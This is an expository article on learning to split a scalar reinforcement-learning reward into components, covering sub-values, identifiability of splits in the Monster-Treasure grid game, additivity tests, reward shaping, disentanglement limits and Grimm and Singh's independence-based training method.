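# Learning to split a single scalar reward into components

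## What does it mean to split a reward, and why learn the split?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error how to act. After each action it receives a number, the reward, and it learns to favour actions that lead to more reward. Often this number is a sum of rewards from several sources. *Distributional Reward Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning* (Lin, Zhao and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of the Atari game *Seaquest*, in which the player steers a submarine and scores points both for shooting sharks and for rescuing divers. The agent receives only the increase in score, whichever of these caused it. Reward decomposition means writing such a total as a sum of separate reward functions, ideally one for each source. Sometimes a designer can specify these functions by hand. Since 2019, several groups have tried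 to learn them from the total alone.

### States, actions, rewards and values

The usual mathematical model is the Markov decision process (MDP). At each time step $t$, the environment is in a state $s_t$, such as the positions of the pieces on a game board, and the agent takes an action $a_t$. The environment then moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and action, and gives the agent a reward $r_t$. The agent's policy $\pi$ gives the probability of each action in each state.

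The agent's goal is a high discounted return, which counts later rewards as well as the next one:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1 and makes distant rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 2 that arrives two steps from now adds 1.62 to the return. The action value

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\,[\,G_t \mid s_t = s,\ a_t = a,\ \pi\,]$$

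is the return to expect from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following $\pi$ from then on. An agent with accurate action values for the best policy need only pick the action with the highest value. Q-learning, a common way to estimate them, moves the estimate for $(s,a)$ a little towards $r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$ after every step, where $s'$ is the next state. When there are too many states for a table, a neural network holds the estimates, and the standard version of this is the deep Q-network (DQN).

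### Sub-rewards, sub-values and sub-policies

A reward decomposition is a set of functions $r_1, \dots, r_n$ that add up to the observed reward in every state and for every action:

$$r(s,a) = r_1(s,a) + \dots + r_n(s,a)$$

Each $r_i$ is a sub-reward. Grimm and Singh (2019), in *Learning Independently-Obtainable Reward Functions*, attach two further objects to each one. The sub-value is the expected discounted sum of that sub-reward alone under a stated policy:

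$$U_i^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_i(s_t,a_t) \,\Big|\, \pi,\ s_0 = s\Big]$$

The sub-policy $\pi_i$ maximizes this sub-value and ignores the others. In *Seaquest*, the sub-policy for shark points hunts sharks and doesn't pick up divers. Fixing the first action as well as the state gives a sub-value $Q_i^{\pi}(s,a)$, which an agent needs to compare actions.

Sub-values add up the way sub-rewards do if they all refer to the same policy. The expectation of a sum is the sum of the expectations, so $Q^{\pi} = Q_1^{\pi} + \dots + Q_n^{\pi}$. They generally do not add up if each sub-value is computed for its own sub-policy, and the error can be serious. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition* (Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, 2019) describes an agent in a small grid world that stood directly below a treasure chest. Moving up would have collected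 the treasure and ended the episode. The agent instead kept moving right, into a wall, until time ran out, and got neither the treasure nor some gold bars elsewhere in the grid. Each component had been trained as if the agent would go on to maximize that component alone. The gold component's estimate therefore included a trip to the gold bars, the treasure component's estimate included the treasure, and the sum counted both.

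The fix is to evaluate every component under the global action, which maximises the sum of all sub-values. Juozapaitis and colleagues prove that the components then converge to their correct values under the overall best policy, given a table of values and the usual conditions for Q-learning.

### Monster-Treasure

One example is Monster-Treasure, a small game that Lin, Yang and colleagues introduced in *RD2* (2020). An agent moves around a grid that contains a treasure chest and a wandering monster. It gets a reward of +2 for reaching the treasure and −2 for touching the monster, and both can happen in the same step.

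| What happens in the step | Treasure sub-reward | Monster sub-reward | Total the agent sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Agent reaches the treasure | +2 | 0 | +2 |
| Agent touches the monster | 0 | −2 | −2 |
| Both at once | +2 | −2 | 0 |

Four different events produce only three different totals, because an empty step and a double event both yield 0. An agent that only ever has to maximise this total doesn't need to tell those two apart, since they are worth the same. The distinction matters when somebody asks what happened, or when the individual rewards change. If the penalty for touching the monster became 5, the empty step would still yield 0 but the double event would yield −3.

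What can separate the two zeros is the state. Monster-Treasure is a factored Markov decision process, meaning one whose state is a list of variables, $s = (x_1, \dots, x_N)$, and not a single undivided label. Here there are six: the horizontal and vertical coordinates of the agent, the monster and the treasure. Each sub-reward depends on only some of them, its sub-state. The treasure sub-reward needs the coordinates of the agent and the treasure, while the monster sub-reward needs those of the agent and the monster. The agent's position belongs to both sub-states, which makes it a shared variable, so even in this toy game a clean split of the reward is not a clean split of the state. (Grimm and Singh use the term "factored MDP" differently, for any MDP whose reward comes in parts.)

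### Supplied components and a bare total

In much of the literature, the components are already known. Reward functions for simulated control tasks are often code that adds up several terms, and MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues (2022), in *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, only had to expose those terms to the learning algorithm. In Lunar Lander, where the agent sets a spacecraft down on a pad, the terms include a reward for landing, penalties for crashing and for using the engines, and smaller rewards for staying upright and slow. OpenAI's agent for the video game Dota 2 had more than ten reward types. When the components are supplied, the algorithm needs only modest changes. The environment returns a list of numbers instead of one, the network gets one output channel per component, each channel learns from its own component, and the agent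 adds up the channels to choose an action.

When only the total reward is known, each step supplies one equation, $r = r_1 + \dots + r_n$, with $n$ unknowns. Van Seijen, Fatemi and colleagues (2017) point out in *Hybrid Reward Architecture for Reinforcement Learning* that any reward function has infinitely many decompositions, including trivial ones, such as two equal halves, that satisfy the equation but reveal nothing. A method that learns the split therefore needs a further criterion for what makes a good component. *Causal State Distillation for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also distinguishes component rewards "given in advance" from those a system learns, and calls for explicit incentives against trivial answers for the learned ones.

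The case for learning the split is strongest when the reward comes from a closed program, like the score in an Atari game, or when nobody can list the reward's sources beforehand. If the reward code is open and already adds up separate terms, anyone can read the components from the code, so learning them is unnecessary.

### Why components are worth having

Most of the evidence that components are useful comes from work in which a designer supplied them. It shows what a good learned split could gain, but not that learned splits achieve those gains.

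The oldest motive for splitting a reward is faster learning. The total value function may depend on the whole state, while each component may depend on very little of it. Van Seijen and colleagues tested this on a $10 \times 10$ grid with ten possible fruit locations, five of which held a fruit in any episode. Each fruit eaten earned a reward of +1. They trained one copy of a network on the total reward, as in DQN, and another on ten separate rewards, one per location. The copy with separate rewards learned clearly better.

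The number of input combinations may explain this. The agent's position and a yes or no for each fruit location allow $100 \times 2^{10} = 102{,}400$ combinations, though fewer occur because there are never more than five fruits. The value of one fruit depends only on the agent's position and one yes or no, which allow 200 combinations. When van Seijen and colleagues removed the irrelevant inputs from each channel, their method improved again, while DQN on the same pruned network got worse. This fits the explanation, but it also means that part of the gain came from a designer's knowledge of which inputs mattered.

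Splitting a reward into components does not automatically speed up learning, because the network has more quantities to predict and their training signals can conflict. MacGlashan and colleagues added components to soft actor-critic, a widely used algorithm for continuous actions such as motor forces, and compared the result with the original on eight tasks. The version with components at first did significantly worse. It caught up only after they changed how the algorithm limits overestimated values and how it reconciles conflicting gradients. With both changes, it scored slightly higher than the original on average, but its scores varied more. A learned split has the same difficulties and adds errors in the sub-rewards themselves, so whether it helps has to be tested separately.

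Splitting the reward can also help explain an agent's choices, even if it doesn't improve scores. A single action value doesn't show what the agent expects to gain or avoid. In an example from Juozapaitis and colleagues, a car that swerves in a racing game may be heading for the goal or avoiding an obstacle. To distinguish such reasons, they subtract the sub-values of one action from those of another. Suppose that in Monster-Treasure moving left has a treasure sub-value of 1.6 and a monster sub-value of −0.9, while moving right has 0.5 and 0. The totals, 0.7 and 0.5, show only that left is better. The differences, +1.1 for treasure and −0.9 for the monster, show that the agent is accepting a risk from the monster to get the treasure. With many components, the list of differences becomes long, so Juozapaitis and colleagues also compute the smallest set of advantages that outweighs all the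 disadvantages.

This use of components has become common. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) counts ten works that explain an action by the reward the agent expects, and eight of them use reward decomposition.

Such explanations mislead when the sub-values behind them are wrong. In the grid world with the treasure chest, the components of the agent that walked into the wall did not describe what it would actually do. A component's size can also mislead. MacGlashan and colleagues found it useful to measure a component's influence, which is roughly how far the chosen action would shift if that component were removed. A component can contribute a large value and have almost no influence, because the agent collects much the same amount of it whatever it does. Learned splits have the further weakness that their channels have no names, so a person has to work out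 whether channel 1, for example, means "treasure".

Splitting the reward also lets an agent reuse what it has learned when the importance of a component changes. Suppose the total reward is a weighted sum of components, with weights $w_i$. The value is then the same weighted sum of the component values, $Q^{\pi} = \sum_i w_i Q_i^{\pi}$, and as MacGlashan and colleagues note, changing the weights doesn't change the prediction targets for the components. For example, take an action in Monster-Treasure with component values of 1.5 for treasure and −0.6 for the monster, which total 0.9. If the penalty for touching the monster rises from 2 to 5, its weight goes from 1 to 2.5 and the total falls to 0. The agent can compute this without new experience, which it could not do if it had learned only the total of 0.9.

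The sub-values still describe the old policy, so choosing actions by the reweighted sum improves on that policy under the new weights but may not give the best policy for them. Further learning may be needed. Grimm and Singh tried another kind of reuse, with components their system had learned from the total reward. They let a new agent choose among the learned sub-policies as if they were actions, in Atari games that now gave reward only in one region of the screen. It learned faster than a DQN trained from scratch in two of the three games, *Seaquest* and *Assault*.

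### Splitting by cause and splitting by time

"Reward decomposition" and "return decomposition" are similar terms, but they address different problems. Reward decomposition separates several causes that contribute to a single reward at the same moment, as in Monster-Treasure. Return decomposition addresses delay, which is the difficulty in many other tasks. A game may give no reward for hundreds of moves and then a single reward at the end, so the agent cannot tell which moves earned it.

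*RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018) addresses delayed rewards. It gives the example of a watchmaker deciding whether repairing a certain brand is profitable. The sale price is known, but the repair costs money now and delivery costs money later. If the watchmaker adds the average delivery cost to the repair cost, there is nothing left to forecast, and averaging over past repairs is enough to decide. RUDDER similarly aims to redistribute the reward so that the expected future reward is zero.

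To split the reward, a network reads a whole episode and learns to predict its return at every step. Each step's redistributed reward is the change in that prediction. If an episode ends with a reward of 2 and the successive predictions are 0.5, 0.5, 1.7 and 2.0, starting from zero, then the four steps receive 0.5, 0, 1.2 and 0.3. The third step evidently mattered most. The total is still 2, and Arjona-Medina and colleagues prove that this kind of redistribution doesn't change which policies are best.

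*Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (2023) lists several other methods for dividing the return among steps, including fitting step rewards to the return by least squares and spreading it uniformly over all steps.

Splitting by cause divides the reward at each step into components, $r_t = r_{1,t} + \dots + r_{n,t}$, so a delayed reward is still delayed. Splitting by time, as RUDDER does, moves reward between steps but keeps the episode's total the same, $\sum_t r_t = \sum_t \hat r_t$. Each step still has a single number, in which treasure and monster are mixed.

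A system can do both. *Zero-shot Policy Learning with Spatial Temporal Reward Decomposition on Contingency-aware Observation* (2019) fits a sum of scores to a reward that arrives only at the end of an episode, with one score for each small region of the scene around the agent at each time step. *Reinforcement Learning with Decomposed Subtasks* (Terzolo, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for training language models on tasks with many turns. It divides the reward for a whole attempt among subtasks, then concentrates each subtask's credit around the step where it affected the outcome. This method falls between supplied and learned components because the list of subtasks is fixed in advance, but each subtask's share of the reward has to be worked out for every attempt.

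## When does the total reward determine its parts?

A total reward alone can be split into components in infinitely many ways. In Monster-Treasure, for example, a $5 \times 5$ grid allows $25^3 = 15{,}625$ arrangements of the agent, the monster and the treasure, if they can share squares and only their positions affect the reward. Two channels output 31,250 numbers for these arrangements, but the observed rewards give only 15,625 equations, so half of the numbers can be chosen freely however long the agent plays.

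### Splits that add up but are of no use

In *RD2*, Lin and colleagues describe four unwanted splits of this game's reward. The last column of the table gives the two outputs when the agent reaches the treasure and touches the monster in the same step.

| Split | Channel 1 | Channel 2 | Outputs for the double event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal halves | $r/2$ | $r/2$ | 0 and 0 |
| Everything and zero | $r$ | 0 | 0 and 0 |
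| A function added and subtracted | $r + f(\text{agent})$ | $-f(\text{agent})$ | $f$ and $-f$ |
| Half of one cause in the wrong channel | monster + ½ treasure | ½ treasure | −1 and +1 |
| The intended split | monster | treasure | −2 and +2 |

The first two rows are the plainest trivial decompositions, and Grimm and Singh give both in a form for $n$ parts.

Adding a function $f$ to one channel and subtracting it from the other is harder to catch, because the second channel then varies with the state and passes a check for empty channels. $f$ can be any function of the agent's position, because it cancels in the sum.

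The split with the misplaced half comes closest to the intended one. Its second channel responds only to the treasure, as it should, but too weakly. The error appears when someone reuses the parts. If the penalty for touching the monster rises from 2 to 5, the "monster" channel gets a weight of 2.5. A step in which the agent only reaches the treasure then yields $2.5 \times 1 + 1 = 3.5$, although the correct reward is still 2.

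A network trained only to make its channels add up to $r$ can reach zero error with any row of the table, so a method needs a further criterion to exclude the unwanted rows. Grimm and Singh ask that the agent can earn each part separately, and Lin and colleagues ask that each part depend on few features. How much the criterion must exclude depends on the structure of the reward.

### Parts that depend on different variables

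Suppose the state consists of two variables, $x$ and $y$, and each part of the reward depends on only one of them:

$$r(x,y) = g(x) + h(y)$$

Suppose also that every combination of $x$ and $y$ occurs in the data. The parts are then unique up to a constant. To see why, let $g'$ and $h'$ be another pair with the same sum. Rearranging $g + h = g' + h'$ gives

$$g'(x) - g(x) = h(y) - h'(y)$$

The left side cannot change with $y$, and the right side cannot change with $x$. They are equal for every $x$ and $y$, so both must equal a constant $c$. Any other split must therefore have the form $g' = g + c$ and $h' = h - c$. By the same reasoning, with $n$ parts that depend on $n$ separate variables, each part is determined up to a constant, and these constants must add up to zero. Splitting $r$ into equal halves is no longer possible unless $r$ is constant, because $r/2$ depends on both variables.

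Whether the leftover constant matters depends on the task. In a task that never ends, adding 1 to a sub-reward at every step adds $1/(1-\gamma)$ to all of its sub-values, which is 10 for $\gamma = 0.9$. The sub-policy doesn't change, because the addition is the same whatever the agent does. In a task with episodes, the agent can often influence when an episode ends. A constant of +1 then favors sub-policies that prolong the episode, and −1 favors ones that end it quickly. A convention can remove this problem, such as requiring every sub-reward to be 0 in some reference state where nothing happens.

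### A variable that both parts share

Monster-Treasure doesn't separate this neatly, because both parts depend on the agent's position. Write $z$ for that shared variable, $x$ for the treasure's position and $y$ for the monster's:

$$r(z,x,y) = g(z,x) + h(z,y)$$

For any single value of $z$ the argument above applies and leaves one constant. Nothing forces the constant to be the same for another value of $z$, so it becomes a function:

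$$g'(z,x) = g(z,x) + f(z), \qquad h'(z,y) = h(z,y) - f(z)$$

Adding any function of the agent's position $z$ to the treasure part and subtracting it from the monster part leaves the total unchanged. Both parts already use $z$, so this doesn't change which variables each part uses, and a preference for few features cannot rule it out.

On the $5 \times 5$ grid, each part is now a table of $25 \times 25 = 625$ numbers, which makes 1,250 unknowns instead of 31,250. The 15,625 equations fix all but 25 of them, one for each square on which the agent can stand. These 25 free numbers can still make a split useless. If the treasure channel adds 3 whenever the agent stands in the top left corner and the monster channel subtracts 3 there, the total is still correct everywhere, and an agent that maximises it behaves as before. But an agent following the treasure sub-policy now walks to the corner and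 stays there, because no other square can yield more than 2 per step.

Choosing the split whose parts are 0 as often as possible gives the intended split. A more specific rule, that the treasure part must be 0 unless the agent is on the treasure, would also work, but only somebody who already knows the intended split could write it. For each position of the agent, the intended treasure part is 0 for 24 of the 25 positions of the treasure. Adding a non-zero $f(z)$ leaves at most one of those 25 values at 0. The same holds for the monster part.

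This relies on rewards being rare. If the grid also had a swamp that penalized the agent by 1 per step, the penalty would depend on $z$ alone and could go into either of two channels.

The network's architecture can also restrict how the reward is split. Grimm and Singh multiply the total reward by shares that add up to 1, so every part is 0 when the total is 0. This prevents the network from assigning nonzero parts to steps where nothing happens, but it also prevents it from representing the double event in Monster-Treasure, where the parts are +2 and −2 and the total is 0.

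### Testing whether a reward is additive

So far the reward has been a sum of the right form by assumption. Given the variables, anyone can check this from the total alone. Take two values of $x$ and two of $y$, and see whether

$$r(x,y) - r(x',y) - r(x,y') + r(x',y') = 0$$

If $r = g + h$, every term on the left appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so the left side is 0. Conversely, if the left side is 0 for every choice of values, then $r$ is the sum of $g(x) = r(x,y_0)$ and $h(y) = r(x_0,y) - r(x_0,y_0)$ for any fixed reference values $x_0$ and $y_0$. When the parts share a variable $z$, the test has to hold at each value of $z$ separately.

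In Monster-Treasure, keep the agent on one square, and let $x$ and $y$ put the treasure and the monster on that same square while $x'$ and $y'$ put them elsewhere. The four rewards are 0 for both, −2 for the monster alone, +2 for the treasure alone and 0 for neither:

$$0 - (-2) - 2 + 0 = 0$$

The reward passes the test. Suppose instead that a reward of 1 arrives only when two jobs are both finished. The four rewards are then 1, 0, 0 and 0, and the test gives $1 - 0 - 0 + 0 = 1$. Because this isn't 0, no functions $g$ and $h$ of the separate jobs can add up to this reward. A network that has to express it as a sum will learn the closest fit. If the four cases are equally common and the network minimizes squared error, that fit is as follows.

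| Jobs finished | Actual reward | Closest sum of two parts |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | −0.25 |
| First only | 0 | 0.25 |
| Second only | 0 | 0.25 |
| Both | 1 | 0.75 |

The fitted parts assign reward to a single finished job, which the environment never does. Less obvious features of a reward can also break additivity. For example, if two events are each worth 1 but a program caps the reward for a step at 1, the test gives $1 - 1 - 1 + 0 = -1$.

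If the test fails, at least one sub-reward depends on both variables. In Monster-Treasure, the sub-states can be found by applying the test to pairs of objects. With the monster out of the way, suppose the agent and the treasure can each be on square A or square B. The reward is 2 when they are on the same square and 0 when they aren't, so the test gives $2 - 0 - 0 + 2 = 4$, and some sub-state must contain both positions. The test fails in the same way for the agent and the monster. It passes for the monster and the treasure at every position of the agent, so no sub-reward has to depend on both.

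Random rewards make the test less precise. If each reward carries independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, the combination of four single observations has a standard deviation of 1, as large as the effect in the two-job example. Averaging 100 observations for each of the four cases reduces it to 0.1. An agent playing a game with many variables will seldom see the same four cases that often, so in practice it needs a model of the reward to estimate the cases with too few observations.

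### Reshaping a reward so that it splits

A reward that fails the test at each step may still split well after some of it is moved to other steps. *Automatic Shaping and Decomposition of Reward Functions* (Marthi, 2007) shows by example that when one agent controls several units doing different tasks at the same time, finding a good decomposition often requires reshaping the reward first.

The standard way to reshape a reward is to choose a potential $\Phi$, a number for each state that indicates how promising it is, and to pay the agent for changes in it. Grześ and Kudenko (2010), in *Online learning of shaping rewards in reinforcement learning*, give the added reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$ as

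$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

They credit Ng, Harada and Russell with the proof that additions of this form leave the best behaviour unchanged.

Reshaping can help in the two-job example. Suppose a different unit works on each job, the episode ends when both are finished, and $\gamma = 1$ for simplicity. The potential is 0 when no job is finished, 0.5 when one is, and 0 after the end. Finishing one job now gives a reward of $0 + 0.5 - 0 = 0.5$, and finishing the other later gives $1 + 0 - 0.5 = 0.5$. If both units finish in the same step, the reward is $1 + 0 - 0 = 1$. Each unit's success now adds 0.5 whatever the other unit does, so the test gives $1 - 0.5 - 0.5 + 0 = 0$. The total reward for the episode is still 1. This combines two kinds of splitting that are otherwise separate, because the potential moves reward between steps and the sum then splits it among causes. At each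 step, the parts now add up to the reshaped reward instead of the observed one.

In Marthi's method for finding the potential, as Grześ and Kudenko describe it, the agent first builds a simplified version of the problem, in which each state stands for many original ones. After a set number of episodes, the method solves this simplified problem exactly and uses the resulting values as the potential. A further algorithm, which approximates functions instead of storing tables, handles shaping and decomposition together. Marthi reports that each addition made standard algorithms learn significantly faster.

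This is limited evidence for learned splits. The method starts from supplied abstractions, so part of the structure comes from a designer. Shaping can also speed up learning by itself, as it did in Grześ and Kudenko's maze experiments, so a gain from the combined algorithm doesn't measure what the decomposition contributed. A potential that is good for learning also need not be good for splitting. In the two-job example, if the agent is sure to finish, the exact value of every unfinished state is 1. Using those values as the potential makes the shaped reward 0 at every step, which leaves nothing to divide.

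### Causes that always occur together

The uniqueness results assumed that every combination of $x$ and $y$ occurs. Suppose instead that the monster always stands on the treasure. Whenever the agent reaches the treasure, it also touches the monster, and the reward is $2 - 2 = 0$. Parts of +2 for the treasure and −2 for the monster fit every observation, but so do 0 and 0, or −7 and +7. These splits predict different rewards only if the monster leaves the treasure. The agent then receives +2 for reaching the treasure, while the splits predict +2, 0 and −7 respectively.

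If $y$ always equals $x$, the data determine only the sum $r(x,x) = g(x) + h(x)$. For any function $q$, the pair $g(x) + q(x)$ and $h(y) - q(y)$ fits the data just as well. This leaves a whole function unknown, rather than the single constant that is unknown when $x$ and $y$ vary freely. The additivity test can't be run, because two of its four cases never occur.

Most data lie between these extremes, and a graph shows exactly what they determine. The graph has a point for each value of $x$ and each value of $y$, and a line connects two points when that combination has occurred. Each line fixes one sum $g(x) + h(y)$. If $g(x)$ goes up by $c$, then $h(y)$ must go down by $c$ at every point connected to $x$, $g$ must go up by $c$ at every point connected to those, and so on. The parts are therefore unique up to one constant for each connected piece of the graph. When the monster stands on the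 treasure, every piece is a single pair of points, so each pair has its own constant.

With 25 positions for the treasure and 25 for the monster, 49 well-chosen combinations out of 625 are enough to form one connected piece. But those 49 combinations contain no closed loop, and without a loop the observed rewards can't test additivity. The split is then unique only because additivity is assumed, and that assumption can be wrong. Suppose an agent gets a reward of 1 for finishing both of two jobs and 0 otherwise. If it has seen the reward for finishing neither job, only the first, and only the second, these three observations connect everything, but the only additive completion predicts a reward of 0 for finishing both.

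In reinforcement learning, the agent's behaviour affects which combinations occur. An agent that has learned to avoid the monster rarely touches it, so few of the steps added by further play help to estimate the monster part. Noise makes this worse, because if only 10 steps in 10,000 separate two causes, the learner has only those 10 noisy steps from which to tell them apart. If the experimenter controls the simulator, an easier remedy is to place the monster and the treasure independently of each other.

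### When the variables themselves have to be learned

All of these arguments took the variables as given. An agent that plays from images receives only pixels, so it has to learn variables such as the monster's position itself. Learning such variables from unlabelled data is called unsupervised disentanglement. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) prove in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that this is impossible without further assumptions.

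Their setting has hidden variables $z_1, \dots, z_d$, with $d$ at least 2, that vary independently of each other and generate the observations. A representation counts as disentangled if changing one hidden variable changes one entry of the representation. Locatello and colleagues show that there are infinitely many ways to transform the hidden variables so that each new variable depends on all the old ones, while the joint distribution stays exactly the same. The simplest case is a pair of independent variables $x$ and $y$, each following the standard bell curve. Rotating them by 45 degrees gives

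$$u = \frac{x+y}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad v = \frac{x-y}{\sqrt{2}}$$

and $u$ and $v$ are again independent and follow the same bell curve. Whichever pair truly generated the images, the images have the same distribution. A method that sees only images cannot tell the pairs apart, and a representation that is disentangled for one pair is entangled for the other. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) stresses that this holds even with infinite data, where simple supervised methods such as nearest-neighbour classifiers do converge to the right answer.

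Locatello and colleagues found a practical counterpart to this result when they trained more than 12,000 models, covering six methods on seven data sets with 50 random seeds per setting. The seed and the tuning seemed to matter more than the method, and the researchers found no way to pick out the good models without labels for the true variables.

Reward decomposition has the same basic difficulty, since more than one answer can fit the data perfectly and more data of the same kind doesn't help. But the theorem doesn't apply directly, because an agent observes a reward along with each state, and the reward can carry information about the variables. Sometimes that information doesn't help. The reward $r = 3x + y$ is additive in $x$ and $y$, but it also equals $2\sqrt{2}\,u + \sqrt{2}\,v$, which is additive in $u$ and $v$, so the agent can't tell from the total which pair to use. By contrast,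 $r = x^2 + y$ is additive in $x$ and $y$ but contains the product $uv$ when written in terms of $u$ and $v$. An agent that required additive parts could therefore reject the rotated variables from the reward alone.

Independence also affects the two problems differently. Locatello and colleagues prove that recovery fails in a setting where the variables are independent. When a reward's variables are already known, independence helps because it makes all their combinations occur. The targets also differ, since a disentangled representation keeps its variables separate, while sub-states may share variables, as Lin and colleagues point out for the agent's position in Monster-Treasure.

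Locatello and colleagues leave open the possibility that disentanglement can work in practice. Real data may have structure that a well-chosen method can exploit, and their proof covers only variables that are independent to begin with. They argue that researchers should state which assumptions their results depend on. The same standard is reasonable for a reward split learned from pixels, because the network's architecture and training procedure may determine which split is learned when several fit the data equally well.

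### Which ambiguities matter

An ambiguity does harm only if somebody uses the parts in a way that depends on it. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) develop this idea for a related problem, inferring a whole reward function from evidence such as an expert's behaviour or a person's comparisons. Several reward functions usually fit such evidence equally well, even with infinite data. For most kinds of evidence they consider, they work out the full set of changes to the reward that would leave the evidence the same, and say that the evidence determines the reward "up to" those changes. For comparisons without noise, they give only bounds on that set.

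The exact returns of whole episodes determine the reward up to potential shaping with a potential of 0 in every starting state, and any change to the reward for transitions the agent can never reach. Noisy comparisons between episodes determine the reward slightly less precisely, because the potential only has to be the same in all starting states. A complete record of the best behaviour determines much less, because any two rewards with the same best actions produce the same record.

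In these terms, the total in Monster-Treasure determines its parts up to a function of the agent's position, once the sub-states are known and all combinations occur. Unreachable transitions correspond to combinations of causes that never appear, such as the treasure without the monster guarding it. Skalse and colleagues warn that a reward learned in one environment is not guaranteed to be right in another whose reachable states are very different. They also suggest that data from several environments could reduce the ambiguity. Likewise, a split learned while the monster sat on the treasure is not guaranteed to be right once the monster starts to wander, and including games in which the two are apart could reduce the ambiguity.

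Their specific results do not carry over, because they look for a total that nobody has observed, whereas reward decomposition starts from a total that the agent observes at every step. Potential shaping of the total would change the observed rewards, but adding $F$ to one sub-reward and subtracting it from another leaves them unchanged. This ambiguity is harmless because, under a fixed policy, adding $F$ to a sub-reward lowers its sub-values in state $s$ by $\Phi(s)$ for every action (in a task with episodes, $\Phi$ must be 0 at the end). The sub-policies therefore stay the same, as do the differences between actions on which Juozapaitis and colleagues base their explanations.

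The extra 3 in the corner does not have this form. It accumulates for as long as the agent stays there, and it changes both the sub-policies and the explanations. It does not change the global action, which depends only on the total. An agent can therefore play well with a badly wrong split, and its score alone will not show the error.

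## Can a split be found by requiring that each part be earned separately?

In *Seaquest*, a player can hunt sharks without rescuing divers, or rescue divers while avoiding sharks. Grimm and Singh use this kind of independence to test whether a split is good. They compare each sub-reward to a resource that an agent should be able to collect without collecting the others. Because the test concerns behaviour, it doesn't require a list of state variables or any assumption about which variables each part uses.

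### Two requirements and one score

Grimm and Singh set two requirements. The sub-policy that is best for one sub-reward should not collect any other, and no sub-reward should be trivial, such as one that is 0 in every state. To measure both, they use $U_i^{\pi_j}(s)$, the sub-value of sub-reward $i$ when the agent follows the sub-policy for sub-reward $j$. From these values they build two sums:

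$$J_{\text{nontrivial}} = \mathbb{E}_s\Big[\sum_i U_i^{\pi_i}(s)\Big], \qquad J_{\text{independent}} = \mathbb{E}_s\Big[\sum_{i \neq j} U_i^{\pi_j}(s)\Big]$$

$J_{\text{nontrivial}}$ adds up what each sub-policy collects of its own sub-reward. $J_{\text{independent}}$ adds up the spillover, which is what each sub-policy collects of the others. (Despite its name, a high value means little independence.) Both are averages over starting states. The method looks for the split with the highest score

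$$J = J_{\text{nontrivial}} - J_{\text{independent}}$$

For example, suppose an episode contains two goals, each worth 1, and ends as soon as the agent picks up either. The agent can reach either one, and there is no discounting.

| Split | Own sub-values | Spillover | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| One goal per channel | 1 + 1 | 0 + 0 | 2 |
| Equal halves | ½ + ½ | ½ + ½ | 0 |
| Everything and zero | 1 + 0 | $p$ + 0 | $1 - p$ |

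With equal halves, each sub-policy earns as much for the other channel as for its own, so the score is 0. In the last row, the empty channel's sub-policy has nothing to pursue and picks up a goal only by accident, with probability $p$, so the score is between 0 and 1. Partial separation gets an intermediate score. If each goal gives a share $w$ of at least ½ to its main channel and the rest to the other, the score is $4w - 2$, which is 1.6 for $w = 0.9$.

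### How the training works

A network reads the state and outputs one number per channel, $F_1(s), \dots, F_n(s)$. A softmax function turns these numbers into positive shares that add up to 1, and each share multiplies the observed reward:

$$r_i(s) = r(s) \cdot \frac{e^{F_i(s)}}{\sum_j e^{F_j(s)}}$$

For example, outputs of 2 and 0 give shares of 0.88 and 0.12. The parts add up to the total by construction, so the network can be trained on the score alone.

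The score depends on the sub-policies, and the sub-policies depend on the split, so Grimm and Singh train both together. Each channel has its own deep Q-network, which learns the sub-policy for that channel's current sub-reward. The training loop has four steps:

1. The agent picks a channel at random and plays an episode with that channel's Q-network, mixed with some random actions. All its steps go into one shared memory.
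2. Every 4 steps, each Q-network trains on a sample from the memory, with its own sub-reward in place of the total.
3. Every 20 steps, the program draws past states from the memory, resets the environment to each of them, and lets every sub-policy play 10 steps from there.
4. The rewards along these rollouts, divided according to the current split, give an estimate of each $U_i^{\pi_j}$. The program then adjusts the splitting network to raise the score, and treats the sub-policies as fixed while it does so.

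The resets make the comparison fair. If the sub-policies started from different states, one might collect more of a sub-reward only because it started closer to where that reward is given.

### Four corners and some collapsed runs

Grimm and Singh illustrate the method on a $5 \times 5$ grid with a reward in each corner. An agent that reaches a corner jumps to a random square and continues. With two channels, the network divided the reward between two halves of the grid. With three, it put the two top corners in one channel and gave each bottom corner its own. With four, every corner had its own channel.

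Not every run ended this well. In one run with four channels, all four corners went to a single channel, and in another, three corners went to one channel and the fourth to a second. Both runs' scores dropped early in training, while a successful run's score kept rising. Grimm and Singh chose these runs to show the different outcomes, so the runs don't show how often a collapse happens. But they show that, on this grid, researchers can identify a failed run from its score without looking at the split.

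The split can collapse because it and the sub-policies depend on each other. If a channel's sub-reward shrinks to nearly zero before its Q-network has learned to reach any reward, the network has almost nothing to learn from. Its sub-policy then collects little, so giving the channel a larger share hardly raises the score, and the channel stays empty.

To reduce this problem, Grimm and Singh multiply each term of $J_{\text{nontrivial}}$ by a weight that is largest for the channel with the smallest own sub-value:

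$$\alpha_i(s) = 10 \cdot \frac{e^{-2U_i^{\pi_i}(s)}}{\sum_j e^{-2U_j^{\pi_j}(s)}}$$

The spillover terms keep a weight of 1. If two channels have own sub-values of 1 and 0, their weights are about 1.2 and 8.8, so an improvement in the second channel counts about seven times as much as one in the first.

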